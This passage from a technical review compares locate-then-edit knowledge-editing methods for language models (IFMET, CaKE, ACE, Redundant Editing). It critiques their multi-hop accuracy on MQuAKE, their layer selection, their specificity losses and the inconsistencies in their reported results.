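The most serious objection to IFMET's scores is that its two-hop edit prompts may overlap with the test questions. MQuAKE tests the Hartford edit with a chain from Almunia to Spain to Spain's capital. If the Wikidata query returned the fact that Almunia is a citizen of Spain, IFMET would edit the model with that same chain, and the score would partly measure memorisation. Restricting the query to MQuAKE's own relations makes such matches more likely.

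Zhang and colleagues describe only one filter on the content of the retrieved facts, which keeps those that the model can already answer, and they state no rule that excludes the preceding fact of a test question. How often a query retrieves that fact probably depends on the subject. Wikidata lists a great many Spanish citizens and places, so a query limited to 50 results is unlikely to include Almunia. But if the subject is a little-known author with one book in the database, the query may return the fact that the test uses. Even then the wording would differ, since the edit prompts are unfinished sentences and the benchmark prompts are questions.

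The cases with four edits provide a partial check on whether leaked chains explain IFMET's advantage. Every fact in these chains is counterfactual, including the one that leads to each later subject. For example, if one edit makes Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and a later edit changes India's capital, the fact that precedes the later edit is Pearlman's false citizenship. Wikidata doesn't contain that fact, so the query can't return it, and exact overlap with the tested chain is impossible. Yet the chain-of-thought score for this group rose from 7.84 percent with PMET to 31.72 percent with IFMET, a larger gain than for one, two or three edits. If leaked chains were the main source of IFMET's advantage, the gain should have been smallest here.

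This check doesn't cover a looser kind of overlap, in which the test question has a new name but the same combination of relations. For example, IFMET may edit the model with "The capital city of the country that has X as a citizen" for three Spanish citizens, and an MQuAKE question may then be about a fourth. A correct answer shows that the edit carries over to another person, which is useful, but not that it would work in a chain that reaches Spain through an unfamiliar relation, such as the setting of a novel.

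Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of IFMET that doesn't use Wikidata. They asked LLaMA 2 to fill in the missing name in sentences about the edited fact, for example by naming a person whose country has a given capital. They used the resulting prompts for the second edit without checking them. With one case at a time, this version reached 26.86 percent multi-hop accuracy, compared with 28.38 for the standard version and 16.38 for PMET. With 100 cases, it reached 22.49 percent, compared with 27.29 for the standard version and 15.50 for PMET. Specificity was 63.32 percent in both settings, about 2 points lower than with the Wikidata prompts.

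These results show that IFMET needs neither a curated database nor carefully checked facts. They are weaker evidence about overlap with MQuAKE, which Zhang and colleagues didn't intend this experiment to test. The sentences still follow MQuAKE's relations, and the worked examples given to LLaMA 2 include Lou Pearlman, who appears in the benchmark. Other tested names may also appear despite the new source, because a language model asked for a Spanish citizen tends to name a well-known one, and MQuAKE draws its chains from common entities.

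A more convincing test would remove the preceding facts of all test questions from the edit prompts, much as Markowitz and colleagues left out the tested links for K-Edit, and then also withhold whole relations. The four-edit cases suggest that much of IFMET's gain would remain after the first change, but they provide no evidence about the second.

Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by inventing temporary attributes. To teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, they write a prompt in which three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and ask for the citizenship of the person in green. The model must first work out who that is and then apply the edited fact, as in a two-hop edit prompt, but no real fact about the person can leak into the test. In other prompts, the edited fact comes first. For example, they give the pages of a book on which Japan and China appear, and ask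 for the page with the person's country of citizenship.

Their method, CaKE, scored more than twice as high as IFMET on the original counterfactual sample in both models, so real preceding facts aren't necessary for a high score. But CaKE trains small additional matrices in every layer with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, and isn't a locate-then-edit method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the prompts. Testing IFMET with the same invented attributes in its second edit, and its layers and update formula unchanged, would show how much the prompts contribute and also address the overlap objection.

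## ACE, choosing the layers to edit by neuron attribution, 2025

IFMET edits layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J, a range chosen from experiments on that model, so anyone using it on another model has to find the right layers again. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, tried to turn that search into a standard procedure. Their method, Attribution-Controlled Knowledge Editing, scores the neurons in a model's MLP layers, adds up the scores in each layer, and edits the layers with the highest totals. They released the paper in October 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

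### Value neurons and query neurons

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) introduced the scores that ACE uses. It defines a neuron as one row u_i of the matrix W_in, paired with the matching column w_i of the output matrix W. The row determines the neuron's activation, k_i = σ(u_i · h), and the column is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. ROME and its successors use the list of these activations as the key vector k.

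A value neuron directly raises the probability of the answer. Its score is

I_value(i) = log p(o | h + k_i w_i) − log p(o | h)

where o is the answer and p is the probability that the logit lens gives it. In plain words, the score measures how much likelier the answer looks once the neuron has added its vector, if the model had to answer at that point.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first word is the answer. Its probability is 3.2 percent. A neuron that adds 3 to the answer's logit and 1 to each of the others raises this to 19.7 percent, so the neuron's score is log(19.7/3.2), or about 1.81. A neuron that adds 6 to the answer's logit and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

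To score a layer, ACE adds up the scores of its neurons. Log-probabilities don't add up exactly, so Yang and colleagues justify the sum with a first-order approximation. If a neuron changes the logits by Δz, then

I_value ≈ Δz_o − Σ p_j Δz_j

The approximation is the rise in the answer's logit minus the average rise across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability. In the example it gives 1.94, close to the exact value of 1.81. Because the approximation is linear, the scores of several neurons can be added to estimate their combined effect, as long as that effect is small.

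A query neuron may do nothing for the answer itself, but its output helps to activate value neurons further up. For an earlier neuron j and a value neuron i, the score is

I_query(j, i) = (k_j w_j) · u_i

It measures how much neuron j contributes to the input that activates neuron i. If the value neuron's row is (1, 2), an earlier neuron that writes (0.5, 1) contributes 2.5, and one that writes (2, −1) contributes nothing.

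This is Yu and Ananiadou's definition. The version in *ACE* is harder to follow. *ACE* describes the score as the product of a neuron's own row and "itself", and its formula for a layer's total adds up value scores instead of query scores. Its graph of the query layers in GPT-J also plots the value score. It is therefore unclear how much the two rankings differ.

Both scores need only one run of the model per prompt, so it is practical to score hundreds of thousands of neurons. However, the value score ignores whatever later layers do with a neuron's output. Yu and Ananiadou tested the scores by removing neurons in Llama 7B. Setting the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5 to 9.2 percent, a larger drop than any of seven alternative scores produced. Removing 1,000 query neurons cut the probability by 95 percent, compared with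 about 1 percent for random neurons. Those tests used single facts such as capitals and languages, and Yang and colleagues extended the idea to chains of facts.

### Removing neurons from GPT-J

The ACE researchers had GPT-4o sort the MQuAKE facts that GPT-J could already recall into eight types, such as nationality, capital and author. When they set the 1 percent of neurons ranked highest for a type to zero, accuracy on related questions fell by more than 90 percent. Setting a random 1 percent to zero lowered accuracy by 9.47 percent in GPT-J and 8.19 percent in Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers.

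The next experiment is the main evidence for query neurons. On two-hop questions, layers 16 and 18 of GPT-J had the strongest query activity. Yang and colleagues removed the top 100 query neurons from each, and performance fell by 46.2 percent for layer 16 and 61.9 percent for layer 18. The number of active value neurons also fell sharply just above:

| Layer | Active value neurons before | After |
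|---|---|---|
| 17 | 28 | 6 |
| 18 | 16 | 4 |
| 19 | 33 | 7 |

All other layers together lost only 12. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since 100 neurons are about 0.6 percent of one GPT-J layer and removing a random 1 percent did much less harm. The experiment is good evidence that a small group of middle-layer neurons matters for two-hop answers and that neurons just above depend on it.

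Yang and colleagues go further and say that the bridge entity acts as a query neuron. Removing neurons can't establish this, because it doesn't reveal what the neurons represent. When they tried to interpret one query neuron in Qwen3-8B, they got words such as "LESS", "retaliate" and "Himself", and Yu and Ananiadou also found few query neurons with a recognisable meaning. A more direct test would be to replace Spain with France in otherwise similar questions and check whether different query neurons become active.

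Two further tests on Qwen3-8B use prompts about the basketball player Tim Duncan. The first prompt was "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". The model was correct in only 3.2 percent of 1,000 samples after the removal of 27 neurons whose top words included the right answer, compared with 59.4 percent after the removal of 27 other high-scoring neurons. Yang and colleagues cite this as evidence of the coordination that multi-hop reasoning requires, but the question has only one hop.

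The second test extends the prompt to ask where Duncan's sport originates. When the edit was masked in the deepest layers, the MLP score at the word "from", where the model must produce the country, fell from 0.95 to 0.56, and its top words changed from "USA" and "America" to "country" and "many". The score at "plays", where "basketball" is the top word, barely changed. The paper calls this definitive evidence that the edit passes through the bridge entity. However, Duncan did play basketball, and the sport does come from the United States, so an unedited model could produce the same intermediate step. A chain with a false bridge entity would be a much better test.

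### From scores to edits

ACE first runs the unedited model on all the multi-hop questions in the dataset and ranks the layers by their total scores at the prompt's last token. It edits the top value layers, which lie deep in the model. It then searches for the earlier layers that do most to activate them and edits those too.

PMET computes both updates, with the same search objective and step limit as IFMET. For the Spanish example, ACE would search for a value that produces "Hartford", then write it into the deep layers and then the query layers.

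ACE uses its neuron scores only to select layers, then changes the whole output matrix of each selected layer with PMET's formula, although Yang and colleagues present the method as a move from editing layers to editing neurons. The objective also rewards only producing the new object, not activating particular value neurons, so in practice the query edit is a second attempt to write "Hartford", in shallower layers.

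The order of ACE's two edits could also cause problems. ACE edits the deep layers first and then layers below them, so the keys that reach the deep layers may no longer match the ones used to edit them. MEMIT avoids this by editing from lower layers to higher ones. Running ACE's two edits in the opposite order would show how much the order matters.

A more serious problem is that the paper describes ACE's edit prompts inconsistently. According to the main text, ACE edits the value layers with multi-hop prompts, but its algorithm generates a "single edit prompt" for each fact. The choice of prompt had a large effect on IFMET. When Zhang and colleagues computed IFMET's deeper edit from direct prompts, it gained little over PMET.

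ACE, like PMET, leaves the attention weights unchanged. Yu and Ananiadou's results suggest that attention is important, since they found that deep MLP value neurons get most of their activation from middle and upper attention layers. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) examined GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B after edits by four methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and likewise found that attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the shift toward the new answer. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT can still work without editing attention, because attention with its original weights can pass on what an edited MLP layer has written. But a ranking of MLP layers alone omits attention's part in carrying the edit to the answer.

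### Where the layers are in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B

Yang and colleagues report that the query layers in GPT-J lie in the middle of the model, well below the value layers, and that both groups stay in the same place for every kind of fact. In Qwen3-8B, both groups lie deep in the model, next to each other and sometimes overlapping, and their positions shift with the kind of fact. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why methods that edit a fixed set of layers, such as PMET, do badly on Qwen3-8B.

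The layer numbers themselves are inconsistent. The analysis in the main text and the experimental settings in the appendix give different ones:

| Model and role | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, query layers | 16–18 | 3–8 |
| GPT-J, value layers | 28–30 | 26–28 |
| Qwen3-8B, query layers | 27–29 | 25–27 |
| Qwen3-8B, value layers | 30–32 | 28–32 |

The main text and the appendix differ by only a layer or two for Qwen3-8B, but they describe different methods for GPT-J. With the appendix's layers, ACE on GPT-J is an ordinary PMET edit at layers 3 to 8 plus another edit at the top of the model. With the main text's layers, the query edit falls within IFMET's range of 16 to 20. The main text also places value layers at 29 and 30, although GPT-J has only 28 layers.

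Neither version matches the removal experiment very closely. The value neurons that disappeared in that experiment were in layers 17 to 19, directly above the query neurons, but ACE makes its value edit in GPT-J's deepest layers, where Yang and colleagues report that value neurons become scarce.

The claim that GPT-J's positions are fixed also needs qualifying. When Yang and colleagues ranked layers with single-hop questions, the top MLP layers were 20, 24 and 16 for nationality, but 7, 9 and 8 for authors. The claim concerns multi-hop questions, for which the positions may be more stable. Oddly, for languages and for sports teams, the nine most important attention layers in the same ranking have the same numbers, in the same order, as the nine most important MLP layers.

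The settings for Qwen3-8B list one set of layers for all facts. If the positions really shift, choosing separate layers for each kind of fact should work better, and trying this would be a natural test of the finding.

### Multi-hop accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested ACE on the part of the 3,000-case MQuAKE sample that the unedited model could already answer, with worked examples and chain-of-thought. The unedited models therefore score close to 100 percent on the old answers, and the scores are much higher than on the whole sample. The table gives percent accuracy by number of edits in the chain. The AlphaEdit rows come from the paper's appendix.

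| Method | GPT-J, all | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits | Qwen3-8B, all | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, old answers | 98.42 | 99.70 | 95.48 | 97.51 | 97.23 | 99.17 | 99.81 | 97.46 | 98.14 | 97.64 |
| ROME | 35.04 | 44.51 | 38.93 | 17.52 | 5.06 | 28.79 | 35.09 | 32.48 | 18.97 | 7.08 |
| MEMIT | 38.58 | 64.30 | 16.87 | 17.25 | 8.16 | 18.67 | 29.84 | 19.18 | 12.91 | 4.20 |
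| PMET | 37.01 | 49.26 | 36.30 | 24.34 | 17.01 | 20.78 | 28.64 | 14.08 | 12.56 | 11.20 |
| AlphaEdit | 39.27 | 47.24 | 37.69 | 29.59 | 28.98 | 45.59 | 54.58 | 48.62 | 27.54 | 27.31 |
| ACE | 46.45 | 45.26 | 50.24 | 36.17 | 43.29 | 58.24 | 60.22 | 59.48 | 51.62 | 47.61 |
| ACE with AlphaEdit | 49.24 | 52.91 | 53.74 | 39.08 | 43.82 | 61.54 | 62.48 | 64.76 | 63.04 | 51.32 |

The abstract reports gains of 9.44 percent on GPT-J and 37.46 percent on Qwen3-8B. These are percentage-point leads over PMET, which isn't the strongest competitor on either model. In the main comparison, the strongest competitors were MEMIT on GPT-J, which ACE beat by 7.9 points, and ROME on Qwen3-8B, which it beat by 29.5. ACE's lead over AlphaEdit, which wasn't in that comparison, was 7.2 points on GPT-J and 12.7 on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B lead is about a third of the gain reported in the abstract for that model.

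When ACE uses AlphaEdit's update rule instead of PMET's, it beats plain AlphaEdit by 10 points on GPT-J and 16 on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B result is the most informative comparison in the table for that model, because AlphaEdit is a much stronger baseline there than PMET. It suggests that ACE's choice of layers helps even when the underlying editor already works fairly well.

On GPT-J's single-edit cases, ACE scored 45.26 percent, behind MEMIT at 64.30 and PMET at 49.26. Its advantage on GPT-J comes entirely from chains with two or more edits, and is largest for chains with four. Chains with several edits always include later-hop edits, which editing deep layers is supposed to help, while many single-edit cases contain only a first-hop edit. Editing a first-hop fact in GPT-J's last few layers probably takes effect too late for the model to look up the next fact in the chain. Yang and colleagues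 don't separate first-hop from later-hop edits, so this explanation is a guess. On Qwen3-8B, ACE leads for every number of edits.

The GPT-J baselines are nearly constant multiples of earlier results, which is hard to explain. Every PMET score is between 2.17 and 2.18 times the chain-of-thought score that Zhang and colleagues reported for the whole sample, both overall and for each number of edits. MEMIT's scores are 3.14 times the earlier ones in four of the five columns, all except two-edit cases. Filtering the sample would raise all the scores, but new measurements on different cases would normally raise them unevenly. Dividing the same number of successes by fewer cases would multiply both methods' scores by the same factor. Yang and colleagues don't comment on the match. Until someone reruns these baselines, the size of ACE's lead on GPT-J is uncertain.

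### Skipping the chosen layers

Yang and colleagues tested whether the selected layers matter by leaving some of them unedited. The next table gives results for the largest omissions they tried, with PMET and fine-tuning for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Version | GPT-J, multi-hop | Efficacy | Specificity | Qwen3-8B, multi-hop | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
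| ACE | 46.45 | 99.8 | 79.2 | 58.24 | 99.4 | 81.8 |
| Without the top three query layers | 38.78 | 90.6 | 74.3 | 45.26 | 91.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the top two value layers | 33.97 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 34.68 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| PMET | 37.01 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 20.78 | 75.6 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.54 | 98.4 | 83.8 | 2.18 | 97.1 | 79.6 |

The text summarises the results as a drop of 16.51 percent without the query layers and 40.45 percent without the value layers. The first number comes from GPT-J and the second from Qwen3-8B. The relative drops are 16.5 and 26.9 percent in GPT-J, and 22.3 and 40.5 percent in Qwen3-8B. Value layers matter more in both models, but by less than the summary implies.

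Part of that contrast comes from edits that fail even on direct questions. Without the two value layers, Qwen3-8B gives the new object for only 71.9 percent of direct questions, and it can hardly use a fact in a chain if the edit failed. Dividing multi-hop accuracy by efficacy to correct for this gives Qwen3-8B 0.59 with full ACE, 0.50 without the query layers and 0.48 without the value layers. The correction is crude because many chains need several edits, but on this measure the two groups of layers contribute about equally to chaining.

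The older methods' low efficacy also complicates the comparison. In these experiments, ROME reached only 64.2 percent on GPT-J and MEMIT 62.8 percent, although both usually come close to 100 percent on CounterFact. ACE's lead therefore partly reflects a higher rate of successful edits. MEMIT scored higher on single-edit chains (64.30 percent) than on efficacy, which would be surprising if both figures came from the same conditions.

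The skipping tests show that the chosen layers contribute something, but they don't test the ranking because they don't compare those layers with others. Editing the same number of layers at other depths, with everything else unchanged, would provide that comparison.

### Ranking layers with the test questions

ACE ranks the layers using all the multi-hop questions in the dataset and is then tested on questions from the same dataset. The appendices don't describe setting aside separate questions for testing. One additional test removes overlap with the worked examples in the prompt, but not with the questions used to rank the layers.

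For GPT-J, the overlap probably does little harm. The questions are used only to choose which few of the model's 28 layers to edit, and the layers are ranked before any edit, so the ranking doesn't use the new answers. With thousands of questions and so few layers to choose from, the choice can't overfit the benchmark much. If the best layers are the same for every kind of fact, as Yang and colleagues report, a different set of questions should lead to the same choice.

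Qwen3-8B is a more difficult case because its best layers to edit depend on the kind of fact, so a ranking based on MQuAKE's 37 relations may suit those relations better than others. Picking separate layers for each kind of fact would also mean making more choices, each based on fewer questions, which leaves more room for overfitting.

Yang and colleagues checked how stable the ranking is. On GPT-J, removing the worked examples or using only one of them changed the order of just a few layers, none of which moved by more than two places. Layer scores in Qwen3-8B also varied little between repeated runs, by less than half a point out of about 137 for MLP layer 27. These checks varied the prompt format and the sampling, but not the relations. Repeating the ranking with half of the relations and testing on the other half would show whether it depends on the relations used.

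*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) shows that a stricter procedure is practical. Shi selects a layer using chains outside the test set and settles other design choices on 200 separate development cases. The rule picks the earliest layer from which attention to the bridge entity can be blocked while the model keeps at least 90 percent of its correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, this is layer 26. By then the model has mostly finished taking information from the bridge entity, which fits a final lookup in ACE's value layers, 28 to 32. It fits less well with the idea that an edit at layers 27 to 29 helps the model identify the bridge entity.

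Better attribution may not lead to better edits. Because causal tracing is often a poor guide to where edits work, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes selecting layers from gradients for both the old and the new fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared traced locations with editing results in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. ACE uses a different score, but it also measures where an unedited model produces its answer, which may not be where an edit works best.

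The comparison on Qwen3-8B has a related weakness. ACE's layers came from an analysis of that model, and Yang and colleagues blame the older methods' poor results on fixed editing positions. If PMET also chose its layers using the same questions, the remaining difference between ACE and PMET would show what query and value neurons add to ordinary tuning.

### Higher specificity than PMET

ACE raised specificity compared with PMET, from 74.6 to 79.2 percent on GPT-J and from 64.4 to 81.8 percent on Qwen3-8B, whereas IFMET lowered it by almost 9 points on GPT-J. ACE's improvement is surprising because it uses PMET's update rule and, according to the numbers in the appendix, applies it to more layers of GPT-J.

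In the skipping tests, editing fewer layers also unexpectedly reduced specificity, possibly because PMET divides the required change among the layers it edits. With fewer layers, each has to change more, and larger changes may do more damage to other facts. Layers that already contribute to the answer might also need smaller changes. Measuring the size of the weight updates and their effect on unrelated keys would test both ideas.

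The specificity measure may be more lenient than usual. Yang and colleagues describe it only as whether an edit affects other facts. Fine-tuning had the highest specificity on GPT-J, at 83.8 percent, whereas in the original ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning did far more damage than ROME. If the other facts in this test are less closely related to the edited ones, it will miss much of the spillover that CounterFact is designed to detect. ACE scores higher than PMET on this measure, but a test on CounterFact would show whether that advantage extends to closely related facts.

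The stronger editors differed little in broader tests on Qwen3-8B. The model scored 72.3 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after editing with ACE, compared with 71.8 percent after PMET and 72.6 percent after MEMIT. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the scores were 83.8, 83.0 and 83.3 percent, respectively. The table omits the unedited model's scores, so readers can't tell how much any of the editors reduced performance.

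### Editing time

Yang and colleagues report 3.1 seconds per update on either model, using four A800 graphics cards, but this assumes the new values are already available. Computing all of them took 26,474 seconds on GPT-J and 27,195 on Qwen3-8B, or more than seven hours each. ACE can store these values, but each fact edited for the first time still needs its own search. The ranking adds roughly the time of one model run per question.

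### No direct comparison with IFMET

IFMET is the closest earlier method. *ACE* discusses it at length and says that IFMET doesn't explain why deeper edits work, but reports no IFMET results in the main comparison or the appendices. ACE beat PMET by 9.4 points on GPT-J, a relative gain of about 26 percent, whereas IFMET had beaten PMET by 14 points with chain-of-thought, a relative gain of 82 percent. These figures don't establish which method is better, because ACE's test used only cases that the unedited model could answer.

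Later work hasn't compared ACE with IFMET. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) includes ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and CaKE among its baselines on the corrected MQuAKE sample, but neither IFMET nor ACE. Shi cites ACE but uses AlphaEdit to represent locate-then-edit methods. A direct test of layer choice could run IFMET twice on the same questions with the same two-hop edit prompts, once editing its own deep layers and once editing the layers that ACE's ranking selects.

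## The same fact written into several layers, January 2026

IFMET and ACE both rely on identifying which deep layers a chain of facts will use. In January 2026, He and colleagues tried a cruder approach, Redundant Editing, which skips this search. They wrote the same fact into GPT-J at up to six depths so that a copy would be available wherever a chain required it.

The method uses ROME's formula unchanged. For the Spanish example, it would first run ROME at layer 5 of the unedited model, which gives an output matrix that makes the model answer "Hartford". It would then do the same at layers 8, 11 and so on up to layer 20, starting from the unedited model each time, and load all the edited matrices into the original model together. The method computes each matrix from the direct prompt and the key at the subject's last token, so it needs no two-hop edit prompts.

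### Why one layer cannot serve both kinds of question

A first-hop edit has to take effect early, but a later-hop edit is useful only after the model has worked out the bridge entity, as *Hopping Too Late* suggested. The person making the edit doesn't know whether a user's question will need the fact in the first hop or a later one.

He and colleagues edited one layer at a time and tested 240 two-hop questions in which the first hop was edited and 359 in which the later hop was. They also asked for each edited fact directly, with new wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

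| Edited layer | First-hop edits, direct question | First-hop edits, two-hop question | Later-hop edits, direct question | Later-hop edits, two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

The two-hop scores move in opposite directions, as the ordering argument predicts. But even the best score for later-hop edits amounts to only about 36 of 359 questions. The paper doesn't report how often the unedited model gives these new answers, so some of the 3.9 percent at layer 5 may not be due to the edit.

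Deep edits also work poorly when the prompt is reworded, which is consistent with the fall in key similarity from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. The vector at "Spain" can only take in information from earlier words, and each attention layer can add more of it. By layer 20, the key therefore depends more on how the sentence began, so a new wording triggers less of the edit.

Key similarity may not explain the whole fall, because attention still has to carry the edited information from "Spain" to the end of the prompt. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found the attention links most closely tied to the answer in layers 15 to 20 of GPT-J. An edit at layer 20 misses most of that transfer, even if its key matches perfectly.

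He and colleagues divided two-hop accuracy by accuracy on reworded direct questions to separate the effect of depth from the effect of rewording. Calculated from the table, this ratio falls from 31 percent at layer 5 to 10 percent at layer 20 for first-hop edits, and rises from 5 to 36 percent for later-hop edits. The correction makes more sense for first-hop edits than for later-hop edits. The Barcelona question, for example, never contains the word "Spain", so a key recorded at that word has no reworded counterpart to match.

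### Accuracy and specificity with up to six copies

The next table shows what happens as the number of copies grows. The two-hop scores and specificity are percentages. Specificity and fluency come from a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits.

| Layers edited | Two-hop, first-hop edits | Two-hop, later-hop edits | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 5, 15 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 58.8 | 603.9 |
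| 5, 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 60.8 | 515.4 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 38.8 | 387.7 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 255.2 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

With six copies, the average of the two accuracy scores rises from 16.1 to 31.6 percent, which He and colleagues present as a gain of 15.5 points, or 96 percent. The whole gain comes from later-hop edits, where the number of correct answers rises from about 14 to 143. For first-hop edits, the model gets about 12 fewer questions right than it did with one copy.

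The damage elsewhere is severe. A specificity of 17.0 percent means the model now assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the true one for 83 percent of neighbouring facts. The fall in fluency means its text has become very repetitive. By comparison, IFMET lowered GPT-J's specificity by about 9 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

The paper concludes that Redundant Editing improves two-hop accuracy "while maintaining language quality", but its results contradict the claim about language quality, and its abstract acknowledges a loss of specificity and naturalness. The overall CounterFact score falls from 90.9 to 56.6. This understates the damage because two of the five measures it averages, efficacy and success on rephrased prompts, stay close to 100 percent. The average of the other three falls from about 85 to 28.

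Using fewer copies still lowers specificity by much more than it raises accuracy. Two copies, at layers 5 and 15, raise average two-hop accuracy by 1.2 points and lower specificity by 17.5. Three copies raise accuracy by 4.1 points and lower specificity by 25.5. He and colleagues advise choosing the number of layers according to the task, but a model that confuses half of its neighbouring facts would be hard to use for any task that involves facts.

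### Does the model chain the facts?

The low specificity also casts doubt on the gain, as it did for IFMET. If six copies make GPT-J output "Hartford" whenever a question is about a capital, it will answer the Barcelona question correctly without identifying Spain.

Several results support this. Copies at layers 5 and 20 score 6.4 percent on later-hop edits, compared with 10.0 percent for a copy at layer 20 alone. If the order of the layers were the main problem, the two copies should do at least as well as the one. The large gains come only with five or six copies, when specificity has collapsed. The position of the edits also raises doubts. In the IFMET experiments, a deeper edit anywhere but the prompt's last token added almost nothing to multi-hop accuracy, yet Redundant Editing records all its keys at the subject's last token and gains 36 points on later-hop edits.

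The edited model also gets worse at the step before the edited fact, which for the Barcelona question is naming the country Barcelona is in. Accuracy on such questions fell from 74.9 percent with one copy to 50.1 percent with six, although the edits shouldn't have changed these facts. He and colleagues don't report what the model answered instead. If it answered "Hartford", it was producing the edited object even when the question asked for a country.

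After first-hop edits with six copies, the model still correctly answered 88.3 percent of questions about the new object, such as who the mayor of Hartford is, compared with 90.8 percent with one copy. So the spillover has limits, and the model doesn't repeat the edited object in reply to everything. Two-hop questions about other countries' capitals would again help to show how much of the gain comes from real chaining.

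### When the edited object blocks the right answer

After a first-hop edit, the edited object is only a step on the way to the answer. Asked for the mayor of Spain's capital, the model may stop at "Hartford". He and colleagues measured how often this happens by removing the edited object from the possible outputs and checking whether the right answer then came first. If C is the number of correct answers before the removal and C′ the number after it, the blocked share is

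(C′ − C) / C′

This is a share of only the questions that the model can answer once the edited object is out of the way. It is 3.2 percent in unedited GPT-J, 29.8 percent with one copy of the fact at layer 5, and 55.8 percent with six copies.

The counts behind these percentages don't match the accuracy scores for the same edits. The second column below gives those scores as correct answers out of 240. The other columns come from the paper's analysis of blocking.

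| Layers edited | Correct, from accuracy score | Correct, as counted | Correct without the edited object | Blocked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 85 | 121 | 29.8% |
| 5, 15 | 65 | 76 | 120 | 36.7% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 67 | 76 | 119 | 36.1% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 61 | 71 | 114 | 37.7% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 54 | 64 | 109 | 41.3% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 56 | 23 | 52 | 55.8% |

In the first five rows, the counts are 9 to 17 higher than the accuracy scores imply, perhaps because of a difference in scoring. In the last row, the count is less than half of what it should be. The rise from 29.8 to 41.3 percent between one and five copies is therefore more reliable than the jump to 55.8 percent with six. Even if the last row is right, fewer answers were blocked with six copies (29) than with one (36). The share is higher because the model can answer far fewer questions even without the edited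 object.

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* provides better evidence that ordinary edits cause blocking. It tested single ROME and MEMIT edits on CounterFactPlus. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, and the question asks what food is associated with the city he comes from. The right answer is now cheesesteaks, and the edited object, "Philadelphia", makes no sense. In unedited GPT-J, the edited object had an average probability of 0.27 percent after such questions. After ROME edits, this rose to 41.03 percent, more than twice the right answer's average of 17.96 percent. After MEMIT edits, it was 25.80 percent, still higher than the right answer's.

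The same paper proposes a remedy called Learn the Inference. It puts the new fact into the unedited model's prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and records how the model represents the subject and what it predicts. It then adds two terms to ROME's search that keep the edited model close to both. In GPT-J, this reduced the edited object's probability from 41.03 to 11.12 percent, and the right answer was more probable than the edited object in 69.8 percent of cases, up from 34.9 percent. But the right answer's probability also fell slightly, to 17.17 percent. Making the edited object less likely doesn't by itself help the model find the next fact.

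### Why separate edits add up to too strong a signal

Each ROME edit adds its shift, v\* − Wk\*, to the residual stream at "Spain", and each shift is large enough on its own to change the answer. When Redundant Editing loads six edited matrices together, it adds roughly the sum of all six shifts. The sum is only approximate because the shift at layer 5 changes the vector that reaches layer 8, so the key there is no longer the one ROME used.

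A simplified example shows why the extra copies damage other facts. Suppose one copy raises the logit of "Hartford" by 8 for Spain, and the key for France is similar enough to Spain's that France receives a fifth of the shift. If "Paris" led "Hartford" by 6 for France before the edit, one copy reduces the lead to 4.4, and the model still answers "Paris". If the effects add up, six copies raise "Hartford" by 9.6, and it overtakes "Paris". The five extra copies help little for Spain, because the first had already made "Hartford" the top answer.

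Meng and colleagues avoided this problem in MEMIT by splitting a single shift across the layers and recomputing what remained after each update. Results from *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* support this design. As the researchers spread MEMIT's update over more layers of GPT-J, the right answer generally ranked above the edited object more often, though success on rephrased prompts fell slightly. They also tightened the limit on the size of the change as they added layers, so a smaller total shift may explain some of the improvement.

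Splitting a shift across layers can introduce errors. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) reports that the resulting error in the weights grows with batch size and the number of successive edits. Its method, BLUE, changes only the first and last of the layers the underlying editor would use, a choice that performed best in the paper's ablations.

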